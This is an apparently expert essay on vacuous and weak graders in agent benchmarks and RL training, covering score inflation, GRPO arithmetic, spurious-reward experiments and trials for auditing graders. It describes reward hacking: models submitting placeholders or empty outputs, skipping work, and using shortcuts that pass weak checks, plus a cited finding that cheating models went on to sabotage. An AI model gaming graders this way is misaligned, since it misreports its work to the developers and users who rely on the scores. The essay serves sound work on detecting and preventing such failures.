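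Partial scores can also make agents look more capable than they are. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The best agent had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which the benchmark's developers verified mark real progress rather than "shallow intermediate states".

The argument is stronger for training. Reinforcement learning often compares a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when all the scores are equal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is

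(1 − p)ᴳ.

*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with eight attempts per group, 66% of groups would be wasted at a 5% success rate and 92% at a 1% success rate. Partial credit can give failed attempts different scores, so the model has something to learn from.

Experiments partly support this argument. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares rewards for training agents under matched conditions. In four of five runs, a pass/fail reward left the agent worse than before training, while a graded reward improved it. A reward with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over pass/fail, so useful partial credit may not need dozens of small items. But in a small test with three runs, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found no benefit from a graded reward on maths problems where almost every attempt failed. The measure of progress was unreliable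 on problems that hard.

In *T1*, each assertion that an attempt passes adds 1/20 to the reward, so an assertion about a heading counts as much as one about the revenue. The paper warns that such a reward can be "farmed rather than earned", and its authors rejected training tasks whose graders were too weak to validate the goal.

### Combining gates with partial scores

One way to keep both signals is to add a small amount of partial credit to a strict verdict. Hu and colleagues use the reward

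R = P + 0.25Φ,

where P is 1 if the agent submits work that passes the strict grader and 0 otherwise, and Φ measures progress from 0 to 1. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. If Φ were the weighted sum from the sales report, the blank template would earn 0.2 and the report with the wrong revenue about 0.24.

The small multiplier keeps failed attempts below successful ones, but when every attempt in a group fails, a blank template could still score highest. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues give a step no more credit than the weakest step it depends on, and they require that the starting files and 14 attempts to game the score all receive Φ = 0. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) identifies the problem that such dependencies prevent, in which a weighted sum credits an item even when the condition that gives it meaning has failed. In the sales report, for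 example, a weighted sum could credit a "Total revenue" heading with no correct figure under it.

A gate can also apply to part of the score. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) built 300 tasks in business software, such as ordering stock at the lowest cost. The grader gives 25% of the score for obeying the task's constraints, 60% for the quality of the solution and 15% for keeping records linked. An agent that breaks any constraint keeps only its partial credit for constraints, so a failed attempt scores below 25% but can still show progress. Some violations set the whole score to zero. Rana and Ivanov confirmed that an agent that does nothing scores zero on all 300 tasks, although it might have earned some constraint credit because it breaks no supplier rule and exceeds no stock limit.

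Strict gates can remove most of the partial credit. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) describes 50 simulated banking tasks in which failing any mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before a payment, sets the score to zero. Of 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 scored full marks and only 130 (8%) fell in between. That suits a benchmark for whether an agent can be trusted with payments, but a model in training would learn little more from these scores than from pass/fail grades. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training models, similarly says that gates requiring a correct answer work only if a meaningful share of attempts pass. For harder tasks, it recommends starting with worked examples or easier problems, or adding partial credit.

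A grader can take a middle course between a single gate and a plain sum by putting items into groups and giving credit for a group only if everything in it is right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical advice by editing a model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the score changes. Under a weighted sum, naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless rewording produced. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points. That drop grew to 2.2 points when the researchers rewrote each group as a single requirement and added a condition that would void it, such as delaying urgent care.

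All of these designs depend on someone deciding which items are essential, and a model may make that decision too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write the criteria for questions about images and label each criterion essential or additional. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If a model labelled the sales report's headings essential and its revenue additional, a blank template could pass this strict check.

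## What a vacuous check does to scores and to training

Vacuous checks inflate benchmark scores, but simple arithmetic can often correct the error. Their effect on training is harder to predict because the model changes in response to the grader, and the mistakes that the grader lets through change too.

### Scores

The formula for ProgramBench's individual tests also works for whole tasks. If a share v of a benchmark's tasks pass whatever an agent submits, and the agent solves a share p of the others, its reported score s is

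s = v + (1 − v)p.

If a fifth of the tasks are vacuous and the agent solves half of the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Anyone who knows v can work backwards:

p = (s − v) / (1 − v) = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

Weak agents gain the most. An agent that solves nothing scores 20%, while one that solves everything still scores 100%. The gap between any two agents therefore shrinks to 1 − v of its true size, so agents that solve 50% and 60% of the sound tasks score 60% and 68%. An agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks solves twice as many as one that solves 10%, but their scores are 36% and 28%. The ratio of two agents' failure rates is unaffected, because 1 − s = (1 − v)(1 − p) and the factor 1 − v cancels.

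Vacuous checks also make a benchmark effectively smaller. If the checks on 20 of 100 tasks pass every output, only the other 80 tasks can distinguish one agent from another. At that rate, the benchmark would need 125 tasks to be as informative as one with 100 sound tasks.

All of this assumes that every agent passes every vacuous task, which is not true of τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored lower than one that did nothing. The assumption can also fail for format-only checks, because some agents produce malformed files. If an agent passes a share f of the vacuous tasks, its score is vf + (1 − v)p. An agent that solves 55% of the sound tasks but gets the format right on only 70% of the vacuous ones scores 58%. An agent that solves 50% of the sound tasks and always gets the format right scores 60%, so it ranks higher.

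The corrected p describes only the tasks with sound graders. If models tend to write vacuous graders when the right answer is hard to work out, the tasks with those graders are harder than average, and p overstates what the agent can do on the whole set.

Weak graders have no fixed v, but researchers can still estimate how much they inflate scores. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 14 of the tasks, at least one incorrect patch passed the tests. Adjusted for human developers' difficulty ratings, the success rate across 134 published model submissions was 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35. If false passes explain the whole gap, they add about four points to a score over all 49 tasks. They may explain less of it, since all 14 tasks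 come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

### The expected reward

Now let p be the chance that a model in training produces a correct output, a the grader's true-acceptance rate and b its false-acceptance rate. The grader pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the expected reward is

E[R] = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises this quantity fastest, which is its gradient, written ∇. If a and b stay fixed while the model changes, then

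∇E[R] = (a − b)∇p.

Suppose a grader accepts a share a of correct work and a share b of wrong work. If a is greater than b, the gradient has the same direction as with a perfect grader, but its size is multiplied by a − b. A grader that accepts 90% of correct work and 40% of wrong work therefore leaves half of the gradient. If a = b, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing about the task. If a is less than b, training makes the model worse. VerifierBench scores graders by the same difference, expressed in percentage points.

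Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several attempts at the same task. In their simplest model, where an output is either right or wrong, p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = η(a − b)p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of a − b therefore decides whether the model improves. They checked this by training a small Qwen model to write Python while randomly flipping the grader's verdicts. Accuracy rose when a was above b and fell when it was below.

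Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect graders. In one, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions. That left a − b at only 0.2, but the model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without the flips. When they flipped 50%, which made a equal to b, the model learned nothing.

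These graders were noisy, not vacuous, and the difference matters because a model can't learn to cause a random error. It can learn to produce whatever a vacuous check accepts, and then a and b don't stay fixed. The full gradient is

∇E[R] = (a − b)∇p + p∇a + (1 − p)∇b.

The last term is the dangerous one. A model can raise its reward by making its wrong outputs into the kind that pass.

Under a format-only check, the expected reward is the probability of a well-formed output, so the model learns format. Suppose that at first 20% of its outputs are correct, 40% are well-formed but wrong, and 40% are malformed. Then a = 1, b = 0.5 and the average reward is 0.6. If training removes the malformed outputs and scales up the other two kinds in proportion, accuracy rises from 20% to 33%, although the model is no better at the sums. Learning then stops because b = 1 and the reward is at its maximum.

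The split may not stay proportional. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, GRPO ends up favouring the kind that was most common at the start. If that kind is a near miss, training with a format-only check could lower accuracy.

### A group of eight attempts

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

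Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `orders.csv` task. Three are correct, four are nearly correct but omit the refund, and one produces no file. The table shows the advantages under three graders from earlier sections. The third, `test_summary`, checks the values correctly, but only if the file exists.

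| Attempt | `content` | `format_only` | `test_summary` with its `if` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (3) | +1.29 | +0.38 | +1 |
| Near miss (4) | −0.77 | +0.38 | −1 |
| No file (1) | −0.77 | −2.65 | +1 |

`format_only` pushes the model strongly away from leaving no file, but gives the near misses the same reward as the correct answers. Once the model always writes a well-formed file, all eight attempts pass. Every reward then equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers are wrong. The only waste is the computing time for eight attempts, and some training systems discard such groups.

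`test_summary` is worse, although it scores better on the usual measure, a − b, which is 0.8 on these eight attempts, compared with 0.2 for `format_only`. The model can now earn a reward either by getting the revenue right or by not writing the file. Not writing the file is much easier to do every time, while an honest attempt may fail. As the model omits the file more often, missing files make up more of its wrong outputs, and b rises towards 1.

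### When effort has a price

Developers often subtract a small penalty from the score for long answers or extra steps, to save time and money. This encourages efficient work if the grader is sound, but if the grader is vacuous, the attempts' scores differ only by the penalty.

In a hypothetical example, `format_only` grades eight attempts, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. Four honest attempts read the data and add up the orders in 12 steps, and four placeholder attempts write zeros and empty strings in two steps. All eight pass, so the honest attempts each get a reward of 0.88 and the placeholders 0.98. The average is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the honest attempts have an advantage of −1 and the placeholders +1. If the honest attempts are correct, grading with `content` reverses the signs.

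Making the penalty smaller doesn't help. At 0.001 per step, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller penalty produces a smaller update, but in the same direction.

This is arithmetic, and it assumes that the model sometimes tries the placeholder. In the closest observed case, an experiment by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge, instead of code, scored answers to maths problems. The trained model's performance collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because it learned to submit empty outputs within about 170 steps.

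### Experiments with format-only rewards

In the best-known experiment with a truly vacuous reward, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained models on maths problems and rewarded any response containing a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that marks a final answer. The reward did not depend on what was in the box. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, improved by 13.8 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, from 49.4%. It gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers and 21.4 when rewarded at random.

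The format reward seems to have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by getting it to write Python more often, rather than by teaching it mathematics. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses. It couldn't run the code, but its answers were right more often when it wrote some. Under the format reward, it soon wrote Python in about 90% of responses. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing the word "python", the improvement disappeared. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points, slightly more than the format reward did.

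Most models outside the Qwen family gained little from such rewards or got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT, from the Allen Institute for AI, almost always wrote Python and was less accurate when it did. The format reward lowered its score, but a format reward that excluded Python raised it by 8.9 points. A format-only check seems to strengthen whatever habits come with the right format, good or bad.

Researchers have since proposed several explanations for the gains, mostly concerning random rewards. With random rewards, a = b, so the gradient above predicts no learning. But the rewards still differ within a group, so the advantages aren't zero and the model keeps changing. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit GRPO places on how far one update can move the model. They argue the limit favours behaviour the model was already likely to produce.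 Clipping can't explain what happens once every attempt passes a format-only check, because all the advantages are then zero.

A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes which layers of a Qwen model switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

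*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. Gupta and Joshi, who consider the question open, report its findings that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have a simpler objection to claims of better reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a good prompt, and the 15-point gain from one sentence about Python supports their argument.

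The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running meaningless rewards as a control. A developer who trains on model-written graders could do the same. If rewarding format alone produces most of the improvement seen with the graders, the developer can learn little about the graders from that improvement.

#### Rewarding a single word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on long sums with deliberately flawed graders. One grader passed correct answers and also any output that contained a chosen word, so it was vacuous on every output with that word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a sound grader. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the code's output, and accuracy fell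 to 0.6%.

When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math's responses only for containing the same word, "python", the model's scores rose because writing Python was associated with good answers. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, it was associated with bad ones. They found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model produced the rewarded pattern before training and how accurate those outputs were. The initial false-acceptance rate predicted the outcome poorly, since training could collapse even when that rate started very low.

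They also tried using a perfect grader for some of the training steps. Where performance had levelled off, using it on one step in ten was enough to bring the model close to normal performance, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. This suggests that a training set with both sound and vacuous graders may do much less harm than one with only vacuous graders, at least where the rewarded habit is compatible with correct work.

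### Experiments with weak graders

More of the research concerns graders that check some of the content but not enough. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". The grader tests whether the submitted rule gives the right direction for each train in the example. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule. The check is weak rather than vacuous because a list with the wrong trains fails.

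Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. They trained one with this grader and the other with a stricter grader that first renamed the trains and cars, so that a real rule would still work but a list of names wouldn't. With the weak grader, reward and performance under the stricter test rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while performance under the stricter test stopped improving, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. Since nothing else differed between the runs, this is good evidence that the weak grader caused the shortcut, though it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

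*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from training on tests that pass some wrong code. Zhang trained small models to write Python, using either the three or so original tests for each task or about a hundred additional ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the false passes in the main experiment went to code that was really wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than those trained on the additional tests, and the share of false passes didn't grow during training.

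The difference probably lies in which wrong outputs the graders accept. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so a model can learn to do it. The faulty Python programs were wrong in many different ways, and a mistake that passes the tests for one task doesn't help on the next. A vacuous check is more like the train puzzles, because zeros in the right fields would satisfy `format_only` and thousands of graders like it, whatever the task. But Zhang's runs were also short, and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model might find shortcuts that these didn't.

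Training on better tests can still produce better models. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs that are almost right, then adds tests that catch them. Qwen3-32B scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on the original tests and 67.8% after training on the improved ones. Giving partial credit for passing some of the improved tests raised the score to 68.4%.

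A grader can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail when used in training. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge maths answers. It became more accurate than the ready-made judges they compared it with, but also easier to fool. The model being trained with it found patterns that the judge wrongly accepted, so its rewards rose while its real performance did not.

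### Format rewards beside a correctness check

A format reward can be useful if something else checks the content, because graders count a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected place. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which changing how answers were extracted shifted maths scores by up to ten points. Teaching a model the format raises *a*, the share of correct work that the grader accepts.

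A small reward for format, like other partial credit, also gives the model something to learn from when it can't yet do the task. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a well-formed file, and all eight attempts at `summary.json` are wrong. Every advantage would be zero without the extra 0.1. If one of the eight attempts left out the file, adding the 0.1 produces the same advantages as under `format_only`, and the model learns to write the file.

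Once every file is well-formed, the format reward stops mattering, because each attempt receives the same 0.1 and subtracting the group's average removes it. Only correctness can then affect the advantages. A format reward is therefore much safer when added to a content check than when used in place of one, though it can't help a model that has learned the format but still never gets the sum right. A length penalty doesn't fade like this, because attempts still differ in length.

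*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) goes further and uses format and length in place of correct answers for maths problems. It presents the format reward as a way for the model to learn the structure of a solution early in training. That is reasonable, but the results with Qwen2.5-Math suggest that a higher maths score doesn't prove the model has learned more than structure.

### Do models learn to skip work more generally?

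A developer's bigger worry might be that a model trained with one bad grader learns to do the minimum everywhere, but there is little direct evidence on this. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train agents with imperfect graders of the kind used for agentic tasks. The experiments above measure performance on the trained task or similar ones, not whether a model trained on vacuous checks later skips steps in unrelated work.

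Some results make the worry plausible. Helff and colleagues found the list-the-trains shortcut in several commercial and open models that they hadn't trained. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but used it more than 80 times at its highest. Models trained without reinforcement learning from automatic graders never used it. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the comparison relies partly on guesses, and some OLMo models that had such training didn't use shortcuts either. But one OLMo model used no shortcuts before an extended training run and 13 after it.

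Stronger claims come from research on deliberate cheating. A November 2025 report from Anthropic, cited by both Rajan and Zhang, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Zhang cautions that this may not carry over to ordinary grading errors. A program that is wrong but passes three tests looks like an honest attempt, and rewarding it doesn't necessarily teach the model that it is cheating. A model that writes zeros into `summary.json` without opening `orders.csv` is a less clear case. It has met the grader's requirements, but it has also learned that it can be rewarded for work it hasn't done.

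## Finding and repairing vacuous checks

A grader's author can test it like any other program, by running it on submissions known to be right or wrong. Most projects that generate tasks run the grader on the reference solution. Finding a vacuous check also requires wrong submissions, and the faults the author finds depend on which ones they try.

### Five trials for a grader

A grader should be tested on at least five submissions: the reference solution, which must pass, and the null submission, the placeholder, a partial solution and a near miss, which must all fail. A partial solution gets some of the work right and omits the rest, such as a `summary.json` with the right revenue and a blank customer.

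The table gives the verdicts of six graders for the `orders.csv` task. Every "pass" below the first row is wrong. "Always 1" is the test script that always records a pass. `test_summary` checks both values, but only if the file exists. "Revenue only" ignores the customer, and "plausible" requires a revenue above zero and a customer who appears in `orders.csv`.

| Submission | Always 1 | `test_summary` with its `if` | `format_only` | Revenue only | Plausible | `content` |
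|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 200, "Ana" | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Null: no file | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Placeholder: 0, "" | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Partial: 200, "" | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Near miss: 250, "Ana" | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |

`format_only` accepts the reference solution and rejects the null submission, so an author who runs only those two trials will conclude that it works. The null trial is a popular safeguard because it takes little effort and needs no knowledge of the task, but it can't detect a format-only check, which only a well-formed wrong answer will expose.

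The trials run roughly from easiest to hardest for a grader, but a grader can pass a hard one and still fail an easier one, so an author needs all of them. For example, the revenue-only grader catches the near miss but accepts the partial solution, and `test_summary` catches everything except an agent that did nothing.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The official graders for 89 tasks caught every near miss, but those for 33 others rejected the null submission and accepted a near miss, so a null trial alone would not have exposed the flaw in any of the 33. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 submissions that the researchers had made by corrupting an output file or cutting the reference solution short.

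Submitting placeholder outputs to the graders in training sets would probably expose many more vacuous ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to review the instructions, graders and environments in three pools of tasks. In the pool from *Tmax*, the cleanest of the three, the model flagged 40.4% of the tasks as having a grader that would pass a fabricated output of the right shape. The model read the code without running it, and according to the paper, it wrongly flagged some tasks and missed others. Submitting a placeholder to each grader would show which verdicts were correct.

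The best way to make a near miss is to copy the reference output and change one thing. If the grader accepts the original and rejects the copy, the change must be the reason. The grader might reject a near miss written from scratch because of a misspelt field name, and the author would wrongly credit the revenue check. Each requirement in the instruction needs its own near miss. Scale AI ran a test of this kind, and none of the 38 graders failed a document with a wrong key number.

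The trials should also use the same code that will score real agents, including the parser and the script that records the reward. Terminal-Bench's parser counted skipped tests as passes, and trials of the tests alone would not have revealed this.

### Trials that projects already run

The pipeline behind TerminalWorld, which turns recordings of command-line work into tasks, comes closest to running the full set of trials. Chu and colleagues have an agent run three trials of each grader, each in a fresh container. In the first, the reference solution must pass every test. In the second, no work has been done, and every test must fail. In the third, the agent makes incomplete solutions by cutting the reference script short or removing parts of it, and at least one test must fail on each. If any trial doesn't give the required result, the agent repairs the tests and runs the trials again.

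Of 5,035 tasks that reached this stage, 1,530 survived, and about 11% of those needed more than one round of repair. Of the 3,505 that Chu and colleagues dropped, about 61% were unsolvable or impossible to verify, and about 37% exhausted their budget. These figures don't measure how many graders were vacuous to begin with. The low rate of repeat repairs could mean that the agent wrote good tests, or that the trials seldom challenged them.

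How much the incomplete solutions reveal depends on which steps the agent removes. A reference script for `orders.csv` would read the file, drop the refunds, add up the rest and write `summary.json` at the end. If the agent cuts the script off before the last step, no file is written, so the trial repeats the null trial and does not expose `format_only`. Removing the line that drops the refunds produces 250, which is the near miss. A pipeline that always cuts from the end could run thousands of partial trials without producing a well-formed wrong answer.

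*CLI-Universe* (2026) describes another pipeline for command-line tasks, in which one agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither sees the other's work. The tests must fail in the starting environment and pass after the solution has run. The paper says this removes "vacuous tasks whose tests pass trivially". It removes graders that pass the null submission, but not format-only checks, which meet both conditions.

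An earlier filter in the same pipeline, meant to discard easy tasks, may be more effective against format-only checks. The solution agent gets a private hint, and a task survives only if a separate agent fails without the hint. A format-only grader would pass any well-formed file, so the agent without the hint would usually succeed and the task would be discarded. The filter doesn't catch these graders reliably, because the agent may fail by producing no file. It also discards sound tasks that the agent solves. Across all stages, 33.6% of candidate tasks survive.

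CLI-Universe also generated new tests for 89 existing Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official solutions passed on 91% of the sampled tasks. This is good evidence that the tests accept correct work, but little evidence that they reject incorrect work, since the official solutions could have passed format-only tests on every task.

Veritas, a system that generates graders, tests each new grader on a submission that is certain to be wrong, such as the environment's starting state. If the grader accepts the submission or crashes, the model writes another, which replaces the first only if it passes the same test. ProgramBench's feedback from a dummy program worked similarly. In both cases, the result depends on which wrong submission is used. If the model gets feedback only on the starting state, it can pass the test by adding a check that a file exists.

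Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark builders has 30 yes-or-no items, three of which bear directly on vacuous checks. The first is that an agent returning empty responses must score zero on every task. The second is to confirm that the code calls its validation functions, which would catch the forgotten `check_values`. Testing with an empty response might miss that mistake, because the test around `check_values` still fails when there is no file. The third forbids scoring any category of task without validating its content. Only the third rules out format-only checks in general, and it depends on someone reading the code.

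### Tests that should pass before any work

Some tests should pass in the starting environment, such as the SWE-bench tests that must keep passing after a bug fix. For `orders.csv`, a test that the source file is unchanged would pass before the agent does anything.

TerminalWorld requires every test to fail at the start, which rules out standalone tests that already pass, such as a check that `orders.csv` is unchanged. The test author has to delete them or merge them with tests of the new work. For example, one test could require both a revenue of 200 in the summary and an unchanged `orders.csv`. It would fail at the start because the summary doesn't exist yet, and it would still detect changes to the source file. The drawback is that a failure no longer shows which condition the agent didn't meet.

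A looser rule requires only that the grader as a whole fail an agent that does nothing. This allows both regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and tests that check nothing. In a grader with ten tests, one test that checks whether the file exists is enough to fail the idle agent, even if the other nine contain only `pass`.

It is better to label each test as a test of new work or a regression test. Tests of new work must fail at the start. Regression tests must pass at the start and fail on a submission that does damage, such as one with a correct summary but an emptied `orders.csv`. Without such a submission, nobody knows whether the regression test can fail. None of these rules helps with format-only checks, because every line of `format_only` depends on a file that doesn't exist at the start, so the check fails then as required.

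Partial credit makes the problem worse, because regression tests can earn points for an idle agent. In Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, a model splits each task into conditions and writes a function to check each one against the final state. The reward is the share of conditions that hold. This lets an agent reach the goal by any route, which is a real advantage over comparing its actions with a fixed list. But if two of five conditions already hold at the start, an agent that does nothing earns 0.4. A developer can correct for this by scoring the starting state as well and using

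(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀),

where s is the agent's score and s₀ the score of the starting state. The idle agent then earns 0, a finished task earns 1, and an agent that only does damage earns less than 0.

### Checking the trials themselves

A set of trials can have gaps too. The audit for VerifierBench tests the submissions as well as the original graders of the benchmarks that supplied its tasks. Yin and colleagues run six checks:

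- Replay compares the original grader's verdict on every submission with the intended one. Where they differ, the researchers go back to the task's requirements to decide which is wrong.
- Repeatability reruns the grader on the same submission from the same starting state, and the verdict must not change.
- Provenance links each verdict to the exact versions of the submission and the grader.
- Input-label consistency looks for a right and a wrong submission that give the grader identical information.
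- Trivial baselines are three useless graders: one accepts everything, one rejects everything, and one accepts only the reference solution. The submissions must catch each of them making a mistake.
- Mutation testing breaks one check in the grader, and the verdict on at least one submission must change.

Besides the skipped-test fault, the audit found a grader that opened a web page in a browser and passed if no pop-up alert appeared. The check therefore also passed when the browser failed to start or timed out. Another grader gave opposite verdicts on the same submission.

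The baseline that accepts everything sets a low bar, since any wrong submission exposes it, even a null one. An author worried about format-only checks could add a baseline that accepts every well-formed output. Only a submission that is well-formed but wrong would expose this second baseline, such as a placeholder, a partial solution or a near miss.

Mutation testing shows why the `orders.csv` trials need a partial solution. Suppose `content` rejects the null submission, the placeholder and the near miss. If the author then deletes the condition on the customer, `content` still rejects all three, because each has the wrong revenue or no file. None of these trials tests the customer condition, but a partial solution with the right revenue and a blank customer does.

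Deleting a check can also leave verdicts unchanged because the check never did anything. For example, if other tests require the same fields, removing a test that ends in `or True` may not change the verdict on any submission. Mutation testing can therefore find vacuous checks in a grader that passes all five trials as a whole.

Yin and colleagues ran this test on 1,410 combinations of task and mutation, and the 222 tasks they kept all passed. In some graders for function calls, a second check hid the effect of the first, so the researchers disabled the second check in both the original and the broken version and compared the two again.

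### Rewriting the `orders.csv` grader

#### A source for the right answer

Repairing `format_only` first requires an oracle, a source of correct answers. For a single task, the author can work out 200 and "Ana" by hand and type them in, as in `content`, but for thousands of tasks the pipeline has to calculate the answers.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) calculates the expected answers from the finished environment instead of using the values a model proposed while designing the task. In its main example, an agent must find out whether a group of suppliers delivers on time. The pipeline builds the delivery tables, including misleading records, then runs the planned solution on them and gets 78 on-time deliveries out of 96, or 81.25%. A separate step checks whether another answer would be equally defensible.

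An agent that writes a grader can also do the task itself and record the result. On a VerifierBench task about exchanging an item in a shop, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the exchange and used the resulting state as the answer. Its grader accepted all nine correct submissions. In the benchmark's common harness, the same model relied on an exchange it had never managed to run, and its grader accepted none of the nine. Both graders rejected all eight wrong submissions, so testing them only on wrong submissions would not have revealed the difference between them.

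The calculation should be independent of the reference solution, or both may contain the same mistake. CLI-Universe separates the test writer from the solution writer, which helps because their answers will differ if only one of them misreads the task. Two copies of the same model may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. On a file as small as `orders.csv`, a person can check the answer in a minute.

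#### Data that separates right from wrong

The correct top customer is Ana, but most wrong methods would also give Ana. Adding the row `Ben,70,paid` to the file changes this.

| Method for choosing the customer | Original file | With the extra row |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total without refunds (correct) | Ana | Ben |
| Largest total with refunds | Ana | Ana |
| Largest single order | Ana | Ana |
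| First name in the file | Ana | Ana |

The correct answers are now 270 and "Ben", and an agent that forgets the refund gets both wrong. An agent can still get "Ben" by choosing the customer with the most paid orders, but adding three small paid orders from a third customer would make that shortcut fail.

If the agent has to write a program, the grader can run it on inputs chosen to test it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give an example in which a program must locate damage in a plate. One generated grader checked only the program's interface and accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The grader that Veritas produced put damage at known points, compared the program's answers with those points, and rejected the placeholder.

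Zhang, Yan and colleagues find such inputs automatically. A language model writes almost-right programs for each problem, and their pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. The model then looks for inputs that would make these programs fail. The pipeline keeps an input only if it obeys the problem's rules and at least one faulty program gets it wrong. The reference solution supplies the expected output. However, the pipeline leaves out wrong programs that pass every existing test, because it can't distinguish them from correct ones, so the new inputs catch those programs only by luck.

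A grader's tolerance can let a wrong answer pass even when the test data is good. AutoGym's example grader accepts an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25%. The tables also contain eight deliveries from another region that a careless agent would include. If six or seven of those eight were on time, including them would give 80.8% or 81.7%, and both would pass. The example grader has separate checks for this mistake. A simpler precaution is to choose data so that each expected mistake gives a result well outside the tolerance.

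#### Comparing before and after

For tasks that change something, the grader needs a known starting state. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds imitation phone apps that reset to a fixed state before every task. In one task, the agent must find a group in a messaging app and mark it as a favourite. The grader checks the app's database for a favourite of type "group" with the identifier 4. A format-only check would pass if the table of favourites contained any row.

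After a reset to a state without that favourite, only the agent's actions can have created the row. The rule as printed would still pass an agent that marked every group as a favourite. Comparing the whole table before and after the agent's run would catch this, because it would show the extra rows.

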